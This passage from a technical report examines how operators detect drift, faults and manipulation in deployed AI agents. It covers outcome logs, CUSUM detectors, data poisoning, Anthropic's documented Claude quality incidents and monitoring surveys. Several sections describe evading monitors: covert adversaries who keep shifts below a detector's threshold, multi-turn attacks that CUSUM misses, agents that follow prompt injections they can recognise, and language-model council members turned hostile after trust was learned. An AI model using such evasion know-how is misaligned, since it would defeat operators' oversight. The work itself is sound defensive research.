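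The newer detectors have trouble with real web pages, though. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) is a benchmark of 38,675 pairs of attacked and harmless pages, most of them built from injections found on live websites. Even the highest-scoring general model prompted to act as a detector wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages. Some models also recognised an injection when asked to look for one but followed the same injection while carrying out a task. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent that can spot an attack will lower its forecasts when it meets one.

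### Poisoned data streams

Many stream classifiers keep learning from new data after deployment, so an attacker can harm them by feeding them bad examples. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) distinguishes this poisoning from ordinary noise, because the attacker designs the examples to be both damaging and hard to detect. When poisoning coincides with genuine drift, even a small amount may slow a classifier's adaptation.

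Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, poisoned a stream of network traffic from internet-connected devices. They either gave some training samples wrong labels or added noise to the measurements. They ran three drift detectors on the classifiers' output. EDDM, which monitors the spacing between errors, raised the most alarms. The table shows two of their five classifiers, with 0%, 40% and 100% of the training samples poisoned.

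| Classifier and attack | Accuracy | EDDM alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Leveraging Bagging, wrong labels | 90%, 19%, 6% | 0, 15, 10 |
| Leveraging Bagging, noise | 89%, 61%, 94% | 0, 24, 0 |
| Hoeffding Tree, wrong labels | 94%, 94%, 6% | 13, 13, 10 |
| Hoeffding Tree, noise | 94%, 91%, 94% | 13, 0, 13 |

For Leveraging Bagging, alarms appeared only when accuracy had dropped, but for the Hoeffding Tree they were useless, because EDDM raised 13 alarms on clean data and only 10 when wrong labels had cut accuracy to 6%. The tree's precision and accuracy on clean data are what a classifier would score by giving every sample the same answer. In that case, its errors were the samples of the rarer class, and EDDM was probably reacting to how those samples happened to be spaced. EDDM had also raised false alarms on 91% of streams in Farran's test, so the number of its alarms is weak evidence of poisoning.

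A related experiment, reported in *Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks* (2026), manipulated the inputs instead of the training data. The classifiers with fewer alarms had low and unsteady accuracy, so the paper warns against reading fewer alarms as better adaptation. All these detectors monitored whether answers were right or wrong, not the probabilities assigned to them, so the results apply more directly to a log's failure count than to its surprise.

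### Why a false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover an adversary

The damage from ordinary drift, such as a supplier's update, does not depend on the threshold the operator has chosen for the detector. An adversary, however, may know about the detector and plan around it. The operator therefore cannot infer the chance of catching an adversary from a guarantee about false alarms.

A false-alarm guarantee does not ensure that a detector will catch either manipulation or accidental drift. It describes only what happens when nothing has changed, so a detector that never raises an alarm satisfies it. For ordinary drift, the operator can rely on a separate result, which puts the detection delay at roughly ln γ / I, where γ is the mean time to false alarm. But that result assumes a change of fixed size, and an adversary may be able to choose the size.

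Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, note that traditional analyses typically assume the adversary is unaware of the detector. They show that an adversary who knows the detector's false-alarm setting γ, the average time to a false alarm, can make the detection delay grow in proportion to γ instead of its logarithm. The operator may then wait about as long for a true alarm as for a false one.

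The premise about drift is only roughly true. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes drift in cyberattack detection as permanent and partly adversarial. Even accidental drift can become skewed towards changes that a detector misses. For example, if a developer tries ten versions of an agent and releases the one that raises no alarm, any fault in that version is likely to be one the detector can't catch.

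Real adversaries also often know less than the theory assumes. A dishonest seller, for example, normally sees neither the log nor the threshold. But Pratap and colleagues found that attackers may not need this information to avoid detection. They applied CUSUM to 6,000 four-turn conversations in which each message looked harmless and only the full conversation revealed the attacker's aim. CUSUM raised no alarm in 87.9% of the 2,526 successful attacks, even though the attacks were not tailored to it. CUSUM is optimal only if the evidence rises on average once an attack begins, and here the score of each message stayed in the normal range.

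The monitor also raised alarms in 15.1% of the remaining conversations. Pratap and colleagues count these alarms as false, but the conversations seem to have been failed attacks, so some of the alarms may have been justified. CUSUM also has very little to add up over four turns, whereas an outcome log can run to thousands of lines.

### Limits on what an adversary can do

An adversary who has to keep every logged outcome close to its forecast can't do much harm at once. In *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025), total damage is the size of the shift multiplied by the detection delay. The maximum damage grows only as the square root of the average time to a false alarm. If the operator makes false alarms a hundred times rarer, the adversary can do about ten times as much damage before the alarm.

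For tool calls that normally succeed 90% of the time, these formulas give a maximum of about 16 extra failures, on average, before the alarm if the threshold allows one false alarm per 5,000 predictions, and about 73 if it allows one per 100,000. An accidental drop in the success rate to 80% leads to about 10 extra failures at the first setting and 16 at the second. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms therefore adds few failures if the operator fears only accidents, but can add many more if there may be an adversary.

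*A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) describes the same trade-off for industrial sensors. It suggests changing the threshold at random from one period to the next, so that some periods have few false alarms and others limit how much an attacker can do undetected.

The figures of 16 and 73 assume that the adversary causes a steady shift and that CUSUM is tuned to exactly that shift. A detector tuned to a larger change would allow more damage. The formulas also count every failure equally, although one wrong payment can do more harm than a hundred failed searches. They bound only the damage that appears in the logged outcomes, so they don't cover the fraudulent refunds in the earlier example.

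An adversary who controls the recorded outcomes faces no limit, since they can make the log agree with the forecasts whatever really happens. The operator can restore the limit by checking entries against an independent source, for example by comparing the payment tool's replies with the bank statement. Checking a random 5% of entries gives a 64% chance of finding at least one false entry when there are 20 of them and a 95% chance when there are 60. This works only if the adversary can't predict which entries the operator will check or alter the independent source.

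### A council with hostile members

An experiment published in October 2026 shows how much depends on knowing the true outcomes. In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, Stan and Napoletano (2026) had councils of three language models debate questions such as whether a claim was true. Their method uses questions with known answers to learn how much to trust each member. If a member is usually wrong, the method counts its support for an answer as evidence against that answer.

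In the hostile condition, the researchers instructed two of the three members to argue against the truth. When both began doing so only after the learning period, the council's accuracy on true-or-false claims fell to 17%. A simple majority vote would have reached 37%; the method did worse because it had learned to rely on those two members. A version that learned without known answers did equally badly even when the pair had been hostile throughout, because it treated their agreement as evidence of reliability. On clean data, about 25 questions with known answers were enough for accuracy to level off.

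Stan and Napoletano tested whether the turn could be detected by comparing each member's record in two windows of questions with known answers. If a member supported the right answer 70% of the time in one window and 60% in the other, its drift on two-answer questions would be 0.10. They averaged the drift over all members and correct answers. Two halves of a clean window differed by 0.033 through chance alone, and they used this value as the noise floor.

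| Share of the window affected | 10% | 20% | 30% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drift | 0.036 | 0.074 | 0.105 | 0.358 |

The drift was barely above the noise floor when a tenth of the window was affected, and more than twice the floor when a fifth was. At that stage, the version of the method that used these records was still only 26% accurate, so the warning came well before the council had relearned which members to rely on. The false-alarm rate at twice the noise floor is unknown, however, and an operator would still have to measure it.

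Suppose the same figures apply to a window of 500 outcomes, which the shop agent takes ten days to fill. If the window moves forward with every outcome, a hostile turn stands out after about 100 outcomes, or two days. If the operator compares only complete windows, one that starts in the last two days of a window can go unnoticed for almost 12 days, until the next window ends.

Cutting the window to 125 outcomes would roughly double the noise floor, so the drift would reach twice the floor only once about 37% of the window was affected. That is about 46 outcomes, so a complete change of sides would show up in one day instead of two. But if a member is hostile on only one question in ten, the affected share never rises above 10%, and only a longer window can reveal it. With 2,000 outcomes, the noise floor would fall to about 0.017, and a drift of 0.036 would be about twice that. An operator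 worried about both complete and occasional hostility needs to run a short and a long window side by side and accept false alarms from both.

The council's own forecasts would probably have revealed the sudden turn sooner. Before the turn, the council was well calibrated and right about 75% of the time. If it had kept stating 75% while its accuracy fell to 17%, its average surprisal would have risen from 0.56 to 1.20 nats. A CUSUM detector tuned to that fall, with one false alarm per 1,000 questions, would need about eight questions to detect it, by the formulas given earlier. The detector would not show which members had turned, and somebody would have to know the right answer to each question.

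## What records of deployed systems show

When a deployed system gets worse, someone has to notice and then work out when the problem began, whereas researchers who inject a fault into an agent already know. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has published detailed accounts of two such cases in deployed systems. In both, users complained while the company's own evaluations showed little or nothing wrong.

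### Three faults in the summer of 2025

In August 2025, users began to report that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. Anthropic traced the reports to three separate infrastructure faults, described in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), gives the dates for the first fault.

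| Fault | Models affected | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September, worse from 29 August |
| Misconfigured servers corrupted the output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25 to 28 August |
| The same misconfiguration | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| A compiler bug disturbed the choice of the next token | Haiku 3.5 | almost two weeks |

The routing fault affected only a small percentage of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but 16% in its worst hour, on 31 August. Because the faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, the complaints didn't point to any single cause. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted it took too long to notice the problems.

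Anthropic gave two reasons, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Anthropic* (2025). Its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most conversations unless users had submitted them as feedback. The company said detailed user reports helped it isolate the faults. It promised more sensitive evaluations, evaluations in more places, and better tools for investigating complaints.

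### Six weeks of complaints about Claude Code

The second case concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company had made three changes to the product, but the underlying service that runs the models was unaffected this time.

On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered its agent's default reasoning level from high to medium because long pauses made the agent look frozen. The company had seen only slightly worse results in its own tests. Users found the agent less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

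On 26 March, it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. The agent kept working but lost track of why it had chosen its approach, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and internal use. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. They fixed it on 10 April.

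On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. One of a broader set of evaluations run during the investigation then showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first struggled to tell them from normal variation in user feedback. Fortune (2026) reports that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response, and that a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the public version, run broad evaluations for every change to the standing instructions, and release risky changes gradually.

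### An audit of one team's logs

During the decline, a user named benvanik published *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), an analysis of 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. (InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes an audit with the same figures to Stella Laurenzo.) The files contained no forecasts, so the analysis measured the agent's behaviour.

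| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit | Edits to files the agent had not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

Interruptions later reached 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls, about twelve times the original rate. Changes this large would probably have triggered a detector on any of the three columns, but their cause would have been harder to identify. Most of the fall in reading came in February, before the first change that Anthropic has confirmed. Anthropic also introduced a new model, Opus 4.6, in Claude Code that month, which could have changed the agent's behavior. In early March the user went from running at most three sessions at once to running between five and more than ten, spread over ten projects.

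The reference period is also a weak baseline. The agent read 21.8 files per edit in the week of 26 January and 6.3 the week after, so the measure was already falling while the user considered the work good. The user had lost the detailed logs for most of January, and Claude itself wrote the analysis at the user's request.

The audit blamed the decline on a cut in the model's reasoning, and linked the decline to a setting that hid this reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that the setting changed only the display of the reasoning. InfoQ notes that the reported symptoms resemble the effects of the three confirmed changes, although those changes don't verify every claim in the audit.

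### Daily benchmarks

Instead of studying real work, one can give the agent the same kind of test every day. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a public tracker that the company MarginLab set up after the 2025 faults. The tracker runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day and reports the share it solves. It uses the ordinary public program, so it can also pick up changes to the product.

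With 50 tasks a day, the success rate has to change by about 13.8 percentage points to reach statistical significance in one day, 4.8 points in a week (350 tasks), and 2.3 points in four weeks (1,400 tasks). If the 3% drop that Anthropic measured means three percentage points, a tracker running 50 tasks a day would typically need between two and three weeks for the drop to reach significance, but the instruction that caused it was in place for four days.

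### What an outcome log might have added

No published log of forecasts and outcomes covers either episode, so what follows is inference. Forecasts about single steps could have exposed the mistakes that Claude recovered from. An evaluation that grades only the finished task would miss those mistakes.

The size of the log matters more than the choice of score. Suppose that steps normally succeed 90% of the time and that the 2025 routing fault cut this to 50% for the requests it affected. If it affected 16% of requests, the overall success rate would fall to 83.6%. By the CUSUM formulas given earlier, a detector tuned to that drop and set to give one false alarm per 5,000 predictions would need about 190 predictions to detect it. The shop agent would take almost four days to make that many, but the fault was at its worst for an hour. If the fault affected 1% of requests, detection would take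 about 2,900 predictions, not much shorter than the 5,000-prediction wait for a false alarm.

The same problem arises with the instruction to be brief. If it lowered the share of successful repairs from 80% to 77%, a detector with one false alarm per 1,000 repairs would need about 320 repairs to detect the drop. A developer who assigned 20 repairs a day would have logged 80 before Anthropic withdrew the instruction. The provider, with many thousands of users, could have collected 320 outcomes quickly. The log needs to contain only probabilities, outcomes and software versions, so engineers could examine it without reading users' conversations.

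If a bug affected only sessions that had been idle, pooling them with all the other sessions in the log would make the bug harder to see. Sorting the log by idle time would expose it, but nobody had a reason to do that before finding the bug. Sorting by software version is a more realistic precaution, since operators know when they release a new version.

The reduction in reasoning is the hardest case to judge, because the same model makes the forecasts and does the work. If less reasoning made the model worse at repairs but no less confident, surprise would rise. If the model also became less confident, surprise could stay level while more repairs failed.

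### Detecting a changed model from outside

Customers of a model service usually can't see when the provider changes something. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheap way to detect such changes. Some services return the next token along with the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely candidates. A log-probability is the token's surprisal with its sign reversed.

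The test sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. The log-probabilities vary slightly even if the model hasn't changed, because other customers' requests and differences in hardware affect the arithmetic. The test collects ten replies from each of two periods, averages each candidate token's log-probability by period, and computes the average absolute difference between the periods. It then shuffles the replies between the two periods many times, recalculating the difference each time, to judge whether the original difference is larger than chance would produce.

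Chauvin and colleagues tried this on 290 altered copies of five small open models. They had retrained some copies, deleted weights from others and added noise to the rest. The table compares the test with two earlier methods. Costs are for a year of hourly checks at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

| Method | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Answers to 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
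| Comparison of 50-token replies | 0.670 | $146 |

The method could detect a single step of ordinary retraining on one conversation. A lighter form of retraining, which changes the weights much less, was harder for all three methods to detect. Cost can end a monitoring project. The public tracker DailyBench stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

The researchers then checked 189 endpoints (each a particular model offered by a particular provider) every hour for more than four months. They flagged a change only if the difference was large in itself and at least twelve standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. When they asked four providers about changes they had suspected earlier, two didn't answer and two declined to give details, though one of them said it made changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody can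 tell how many of the 37 were real or how many changes the strict rule missed.

Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model services, returned log-probabilities. For the others, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, proposed a test called B3IT, which needs only the reply. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the reply. At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but at a tie it gives sometimes one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

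B3IT finds such prompts by sending many short inputs three times each and keeping those that produce different replies. It records 50 replies to each of five prompts as a reference, and each later check needs three replies per prompt. One prompt would not be enough, because an unchanged model gives the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time.

In laboratory tests, B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.90 for $2.20 a year. That is more than the log-probability test costs, but about a thirtieth of the price of the nearest rival that also uses replies alone. In a 23-day trial with daily checks on 53 endpoints, it found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, showing that the company had redirected requests for Mistral's seven-billion-parameter model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. A change counted only if the replies had been stable for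 at least four days and then differed for at least four more, so the trial could not have given a same-day warning.

Both tests detect that a model has changed, but not whether it has become worse. The larger Mistral model may well have been an improvement for many customers. The log-probability test also flagged what was probably just a cosmetic change in how the service splits text into tokens, since the probabilities had stayed the same. Conversely, a test of Anthropic's underlying service in March 2026 would have found nothing, because the faults were in Claude Code. An operator could use such a test to learn when a model changed, and an outcome log to judge whether the change did any harm.

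### Calibration drift in medicine

Doctors use models to forecast whether patients will survive, and hospitals eventually learn whether they did, so medicine has a longer record of comparing forecasts with outcomes than AI agents have. Drift in these models can be slow. Developers updated EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, twelve years after they built it. QRISK, which forecasts heart attacks and strokes, is updated every year.

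During COVID-19, the same process took only months. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (Levy, Coppa and colleagues, 2022) used records of 34,912 patients in the hospitals of Northwell Health, a New York health system, from March 2020 to spring 2022. The researchers built a model on 7,346 patients to estimate each patient's chance of surviving for 28 days, tested it on 1,889 from another hospital, and then ran it unchanged on 25,677 later patients.

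The model ranked later patients by risk about as well as those in the first test, with an AUROC of 0.758 compared with 0.772. But its calibration got much worse, with the average gap between forecast and observed survival growing from 4.7 to 11.9 percentage points as survival rose from 77.0% in the earlier groups to 89.1% among the later patients.

This drift would probably have lowered average surprise. If the model had given every patient a 77% chance of survival, its average surprise would have fallen from 0.54 to 0.39 nats, and its excess surprise from zero to −0.15. The real forecasts differed between patients, but both measures should still have fallen if the model mostly underestimated survival. An alarm for rising surprise alone would have missed this calibration failure, which matters because doctors might give scarce treatment to patients who no longer need it.

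Levy and colleagues monitored calibration directly, using a window of the latest 2,000 patients that moved forward 500 at a time. Their system corrected the model whenever the average calibration gap exceeded 3 points, which cut the gap to 1.6 points. Shifting all forecasts by the same amount on the log-odds scale did almost as well, leaving 2.1 points, so most of the error was the same for everyone. With steps of 500 patients and a 28-day wait for outcomes, the alarm would have come weeks after a change, although the researchers describe the drift as "immediately detected".

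### Outcomes that arrive late

In the COVID-19 data, a death was known at once, but survival was certain only on day 28. If hospitals had scored each outcome as it arrived, a new wave of patients would have produced deaths first and survivals weeks later, and the model would have looked too optimistic at the start of every wave. Levy and colleagues avoided this by leaving out anyone admitted too recently for a full 28 days of follow-up.

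An AI agent's log often records failures later than successes. Suppose the shop agent sends 50 messages daily and forecasts a 0.60 chance that each customer will reply within a day. Replies arrive the same day, but the agent can't record a missing reply until the next day. On a normal day, the log gains 30 successes and 20 failures. If the shop then halves the number of messages, on the first day the log gains 15 successes from the new messages and 20 failures from the day before. The apparent success rate drops to 43%, and average excess surprise rises to about two standard deviations above zero, even though only the volume of work has changed.

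Scoring a group of forecasts only after the deadline has passed for all of them removes the bias, but it delays the scoring of every success until the slowest failure is recorded. Some failures have no natural deadline. InfoQ quotes a Claude Code user who warned that quality drops in automated pipelines are "silent until 3 tasks downstream". A log that had already recorded the first task as a success would need to be corrected.

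### Forecasts that change what they predict

If a model predicts sepsis, doctors may give antibiotics early and prevent the illness. The prediction then looks wrong because doctors acted on it. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) examines how to monitor such a model.

The simplest solution is to score only untreated patients, but their overall rate of illness can change even if the model is as accurate as before. Doctors treat mainly those at high risk, so the untreated are an unusual group, and their make-up shifts as doctors learn to trust the model. Feng and colleagues propose monitoring calibration instead of the overall rate. They prove that a detector can then ignore the treated patients if either of two conditions holds.

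Under the first condition, the decision to treat depends on the forecast and other recorded facts, but on nothing else related to the patient's prospects. Untreated patients with a 20% forecast then represent all patients with a 20% forecast.

The second condition allows doctors to use information that the records lack, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose the true untreated risk in the 20% group is 20%, but doctors spot and treat some of the sicker patients, so only 15% of the untreated fall ill. If the true risk rises to 30% and the bias stays at 5 points, the untreated rate rises to 25%, so the 10-point increase is still visible. If doctors instead get better at spotting the sicker patients, the untreated rate may fall to 10% even though the true risk hasn't changed, and a detector could raise a false alarm.

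Earlier outcomes must also not affect the next one once the forecast is known. A hospital that keeps retraining its model therefore has to use separate patients for retraining and for monitoring.

The detector is a version of CUSUM that adds up scores. Here a score measures how strongly an observation suggests that the model's parameters should shift. In logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, it equals the forecast error multiplied by the model's input. If the input is the logarithm of the forecast odds, the score is

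(y − p) ln(p/(1 − p))

which is excess surprise with its sign reversed. With a constant as the input, the score is the plain forecast error. An operator could therefore monitor excess surprise and the plain error with the same detector.

The detector estimates normal behaviour from earlier data only, so an observation can't affect the baseline it is compared with. It simulates many runs in which nothing changes and sets the alarm threshold so that only a small share of them cross it. The threshold changes over time because the mix of patients changes. The method limits the chance of a false alarm over a fixed monitoring period, whereas an e-process can limit it indefinitely. The guarantee also holds only approximately, for large samples, and requires the statistical model to have the right form.

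Feng and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. An unchanged version of the model triggered an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a version they continually retrained stayed well calibrated.

An AI agent can meet the first condition more easily than a doctor. Suppose the shop agent hands every refund with a forecast below 0.70 to a human and processes the rest. The forecast alone decides who does the work, so the agent's own refunds fairly represent all refunds with forecasts of 0.70 or more. But the log contains no evidence about the agent's performance below 0.70, so it would not reveal drift there. Doctors who trust a model completely create the same gap, because they leave no high-risk patients untreated.

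### When only some outcomes are known

Operators often have to pay people to check an agent's work and can afford to check only part of it. If they choose entries at random, they get a fair sample, and the main drawback is slower detection. In the earlier example, the shop agent's detector took two days and about 20 failures to detect a fall in success from 90% to 80%. If operators checked a random tenth of outcomes and kept the false alarm rate at one per 100 days, detection would take about ten days and 100 failures.

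Complaints are an easier source of outcomes to collect, but a biased one. Suppose users report 5% of failures and 0.5% of successes. If a tenth of tasks fail, 53% of the reports concern failures. If the failure rate doubles, this share rises to 71%. But if the failure rate stays the same and a discussion on social media makes users twice as likely to report a failure, the share rises to 69%. The two increases are nearly the same, which helps explain why Anthropic had trouble interpreting the first complaints in March 2026. Reports are safe to monitor only if people's reporting habits stay constant, much as the bias does in Feng and colleagues' second condition.

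A compromise is to check risky entries more often and weight the results. An operator might check every forecast below 0.70 and a random 5% of the rest, counting each of those random checks twenty times. Feng and colleagues warn against weighting in hospitals, because nobody knows exactly how likely a doctor was to treat a given patient, and very small probabilities make the results unstable. An agent's operator sets the probability of each check and so knows it exactly, but small probabilities still make the results unstable. One failure after a 0.95 forecast has an excess surprise of 2.8 nats, which a weight of twenty turns into 56, so a single unlucky check could set off an alarm.

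### Faults that never enter the record

The dates of even a well-documented fault may be uncertain. The audit of Claude Code places the start of the decline in mid-February, while Anthropic's account begins on 4 March. The end is also disputed. InfoQ reports one user's claim that the instruction to be brief was still present after Anthropic said it had withdrawn it. An alarm on 10 March would be six days late if the decline began on 4 March, but more than three weeks late if it began in mid-February. An alarm on 1 March would count as false if the 4 March date is used.

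Published cases are also a selective sample, because someone had to notice and explain each fault. For instance, Claude Code users have complained that it passes work to a cheaper model more often than they expect, which they can see only in detailed logs. Suppose people notice nine in ten severe faults and one in ten mild ones, and mild faults are nine times as common. The two kinds would then appear equally often in the published record. An estimate from this record of how quickly users notice a decline would be too favourable, because it would omit the faults that nobody noticed.

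## How monitoring is done in practice and what alarms cost

Most teams that run machine-learning systems already monitor them in some way, so alarms from an outcome log would add to those they already receive. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, used a 25-question survey to ask 91 practitioners in 11 countries about faults in their deployed systems and how they find and fix them. Of the respondents, 77% said they monitor their systems: 47% mainly with automated tools, 19% by hand, 9% through user feedback and 2% with a mixture.

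### What teams monitor

*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examines in more detail what teams record. It draws on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail.

| What teams track | Focus groups (of 7) |
|---|---|
| The model's predictions, such as the share of positive answers | 6 |
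| Inputs at the moment of prediction | 5 |
| Actions taken because of the predictions | 4 |
| Outcomes, such as sales or prevented losses | 4 |
| Accuracy, when feedback is available | 3 |
| Speed and health of the service | 3 |

The published literature has a similar emphasis. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 academic sources and 57 tool websites, preprints and other informal publications. These most often described monitoring operational performance (such as latency and error rates), changes in inputs, safety, and changes in predictions. Only two described monitoring concept drift, a change in how inputs relate to outcomes, which is the change most likely to make an agent's forecasts wrong.

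None of the three studies reports a team that scores stated probabilities against outcomes, whether by surprisal or the Brier score. The closest practice is tracking accuracy. The survey's summary of performance measures lists accuracy, precision, recall and error rates but no measure of calibration, though some teams store confidence scores.

Missing outcomes are part of the reason. Focus group participants described feedback that came too late and products that gave customers no way to send any. In some cases the system's action hid the outcome, since nobody learns how a customer would have responded to an offer the system didn't make. One team therefore made predictions for a small share of traffic without acting on them. Others couldn't do this because of regulation or the risk to the business.

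Teams that run agents often rely on people to judge the outcomes. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) combined 20 case studies with a survey of 86 practitioners who had deployed systems. It found that 74% of agents in use depended mainly on human evaluation, and 68% took at most ten steps before a human stepped in. Where people already check the work, recording their verdict next to the agent's forecast would take little extra work.

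### Thresholds and alert fatigue

Alert fatigue happens when people get so many false or trivial alarms that they stop paying attention. None of these studies measures how common it is. In the 2025 survey, only 34% of participants, about 31 people, answered the open question about difficulties. The largest theme, with 40%, was the extra work of monitoring, which included false alarms, storage costs and learning new tools. Two of the seven focus groups complained of many false positives. In the 2026 review, 15 publications described poor alerts or badly set thresholds as a problem, but that number doesn't show how many teams have it.

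Fixed thresholds were common in the survey, and respondents described setting them as tedious manual work. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (Sisodia, 2026), an analysis of five research papers, also describes thresholds as set by hand. Some thresholds come from knowledge of the business. One focus group expected about 5% of its model's answers to be positive and would treat a jump to 20% as a clear sign of trouble. Others are conventions, like the limit of 0.2 for the population stability index, which can raise an alarm almost daily on small batches. None of the three studies reports the resulting false-alarm rates.

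Combining signals can reduce false alarms. One team reacted only when missing values rose and predictions shifted at the same time. The operator of an outcome log could raise an alarm only when both excess surprise and the failure count rise, but would then miss changes that affect only one of them.

Surveys can show which monitoring habits and complaints are common, but not whether the monitoring works. In the 2025 survey, 44% of participants said that finding and fixing a fault took one to two days, and about 40% said three days or more. The question combined detection with repair, so the answers don't show how long detection alone took. More than three quarters of the participants lived in Pakistan, Australia or the United States, and those who agreed to take part may monitor more than most. Naveed and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which found that most deployed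 models had no monitoring. Leest and colleagues recorded what people said they did, but didn't inspect their dashboards or alert settings.

The review found little evidence that monitoring methods and tools are effective. Of 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 had an offline or controlled one, and nine had one in live production. The evidence was weakest for generative AI, where 33 of 50 sources were tool websites. After three workshops and a literature review, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, reports repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring methods.

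### Amazon's advice for agents

Vendors have filled some of this gap with their own recommendations. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells cloud computing and monitoring tools, advises operators in *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* to record each agent's normal behaviour for two to four weeks. The suggested measures include how many reasoning steps the agent takes, which tools it uses, how often it completes a task or passes it to a human, and how its confidence scores are distributed. AWS then recommends a detector whose limits adapt to the data, because fixed thresholds miss gradual change. AWS gives no measured detection delays or false-alarm rates for this approach.

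An operator who followed the advice would have the confidence scores and task outcomes that make up an outcome log, but would monitor them separately. If an agent stayed at 90% confidence while its completion rate fell, the operator could detect the change from the completion rate alone. But if the agent became more confident on tasks it fails and less confident on tasks it completes, the confidence scores and the completion rate could both look normal. The operator would detect the problem only by comparing each confidence score with the outcome of that task.

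Two to four weeks is a reasonable start for the shop agent from the earlier examples, which resolves 50 predictions a day. That period would supply 700 to 1,400 predictions, enough to estimate a 10% failure rate to within about two percentage points.

### Why most alarms may be false

The share of alarms that are real depends on how often real changes happen as well as on the detector. In an invented example, a company runs 200 agents, each of which resolves 100 predictions a day and undergoes two real changes a year. Each change cuts the agent's success rate from 90% to 80%. Across the company, there are 20,000 predictions and about 1.1 real changes a day.

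Lowering the false alarm rate from one per 1,000 predictions to one per 100,000 reduces the false alarms staff get from 20 a day to one every five days, and raises the share of alarms that are real from only about 5% to about 85%. It also increases the delay in detecting drift from 66 to 167 predictions, or from about 0.7 to 1.7 days.

Two changes a year is a plausible guess, since the hourly checks of model services described earlier found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If real changes were ten times rarer, only about 35% of alarms would be real even at the stricter setting.

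The best threshold depends on how much a failure costs compared with investigating a false alarm. In this example, the stricter setting saves almost 20 investigations a day and adds about 11 failures. The total cost is lowest at about one false alarm per 8,000 predictions if a failure and an investigation cost the same, and at about one per 900 if a failure costs ten times as much.

At one false alarm per 8,000 predictions, only about three in ten alarms are real, so a majority of false alarms doesn't prove that the threshold is wrong. But the calculation assumes that staff examine every alarm with equal care. If they start to ignore alarms, real changes last longer, and a stricter threshold becomes better.

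### Which predictions to log, and in how many streams

The most useful predictions are about outcomes that arrive quickly, that software can record without human help, and that affect whether the work gets done. Near-certain predictions add little evidence of a moderate change. If the odds of failure double, a forecast of 0.60 provides about 16 times as much evidence on average as a forecast of 0.99. A moderate change can therefore take a long time to show up in a log full of routine calls, even if the log is long. Those calls are still worth keeping, because a tool that breaks completely produces several highly surprising failures in a row.

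The operator also has to decide which predictions to pool. Suppose the company in the example accepts one false alarm a day in total, which is one per 20,000 predictions. The delay is then about 131 predictions, but the time this takes depends on the grouping:

| Grouping | Predictions per stream per day | Time to detect a fall to 80% in that stream |
|---|---|---|
| All agents together | 20,000 | 9 minutes |
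| One stream for each of ten tools, across all agents | 2,000 | 1.6 hours |
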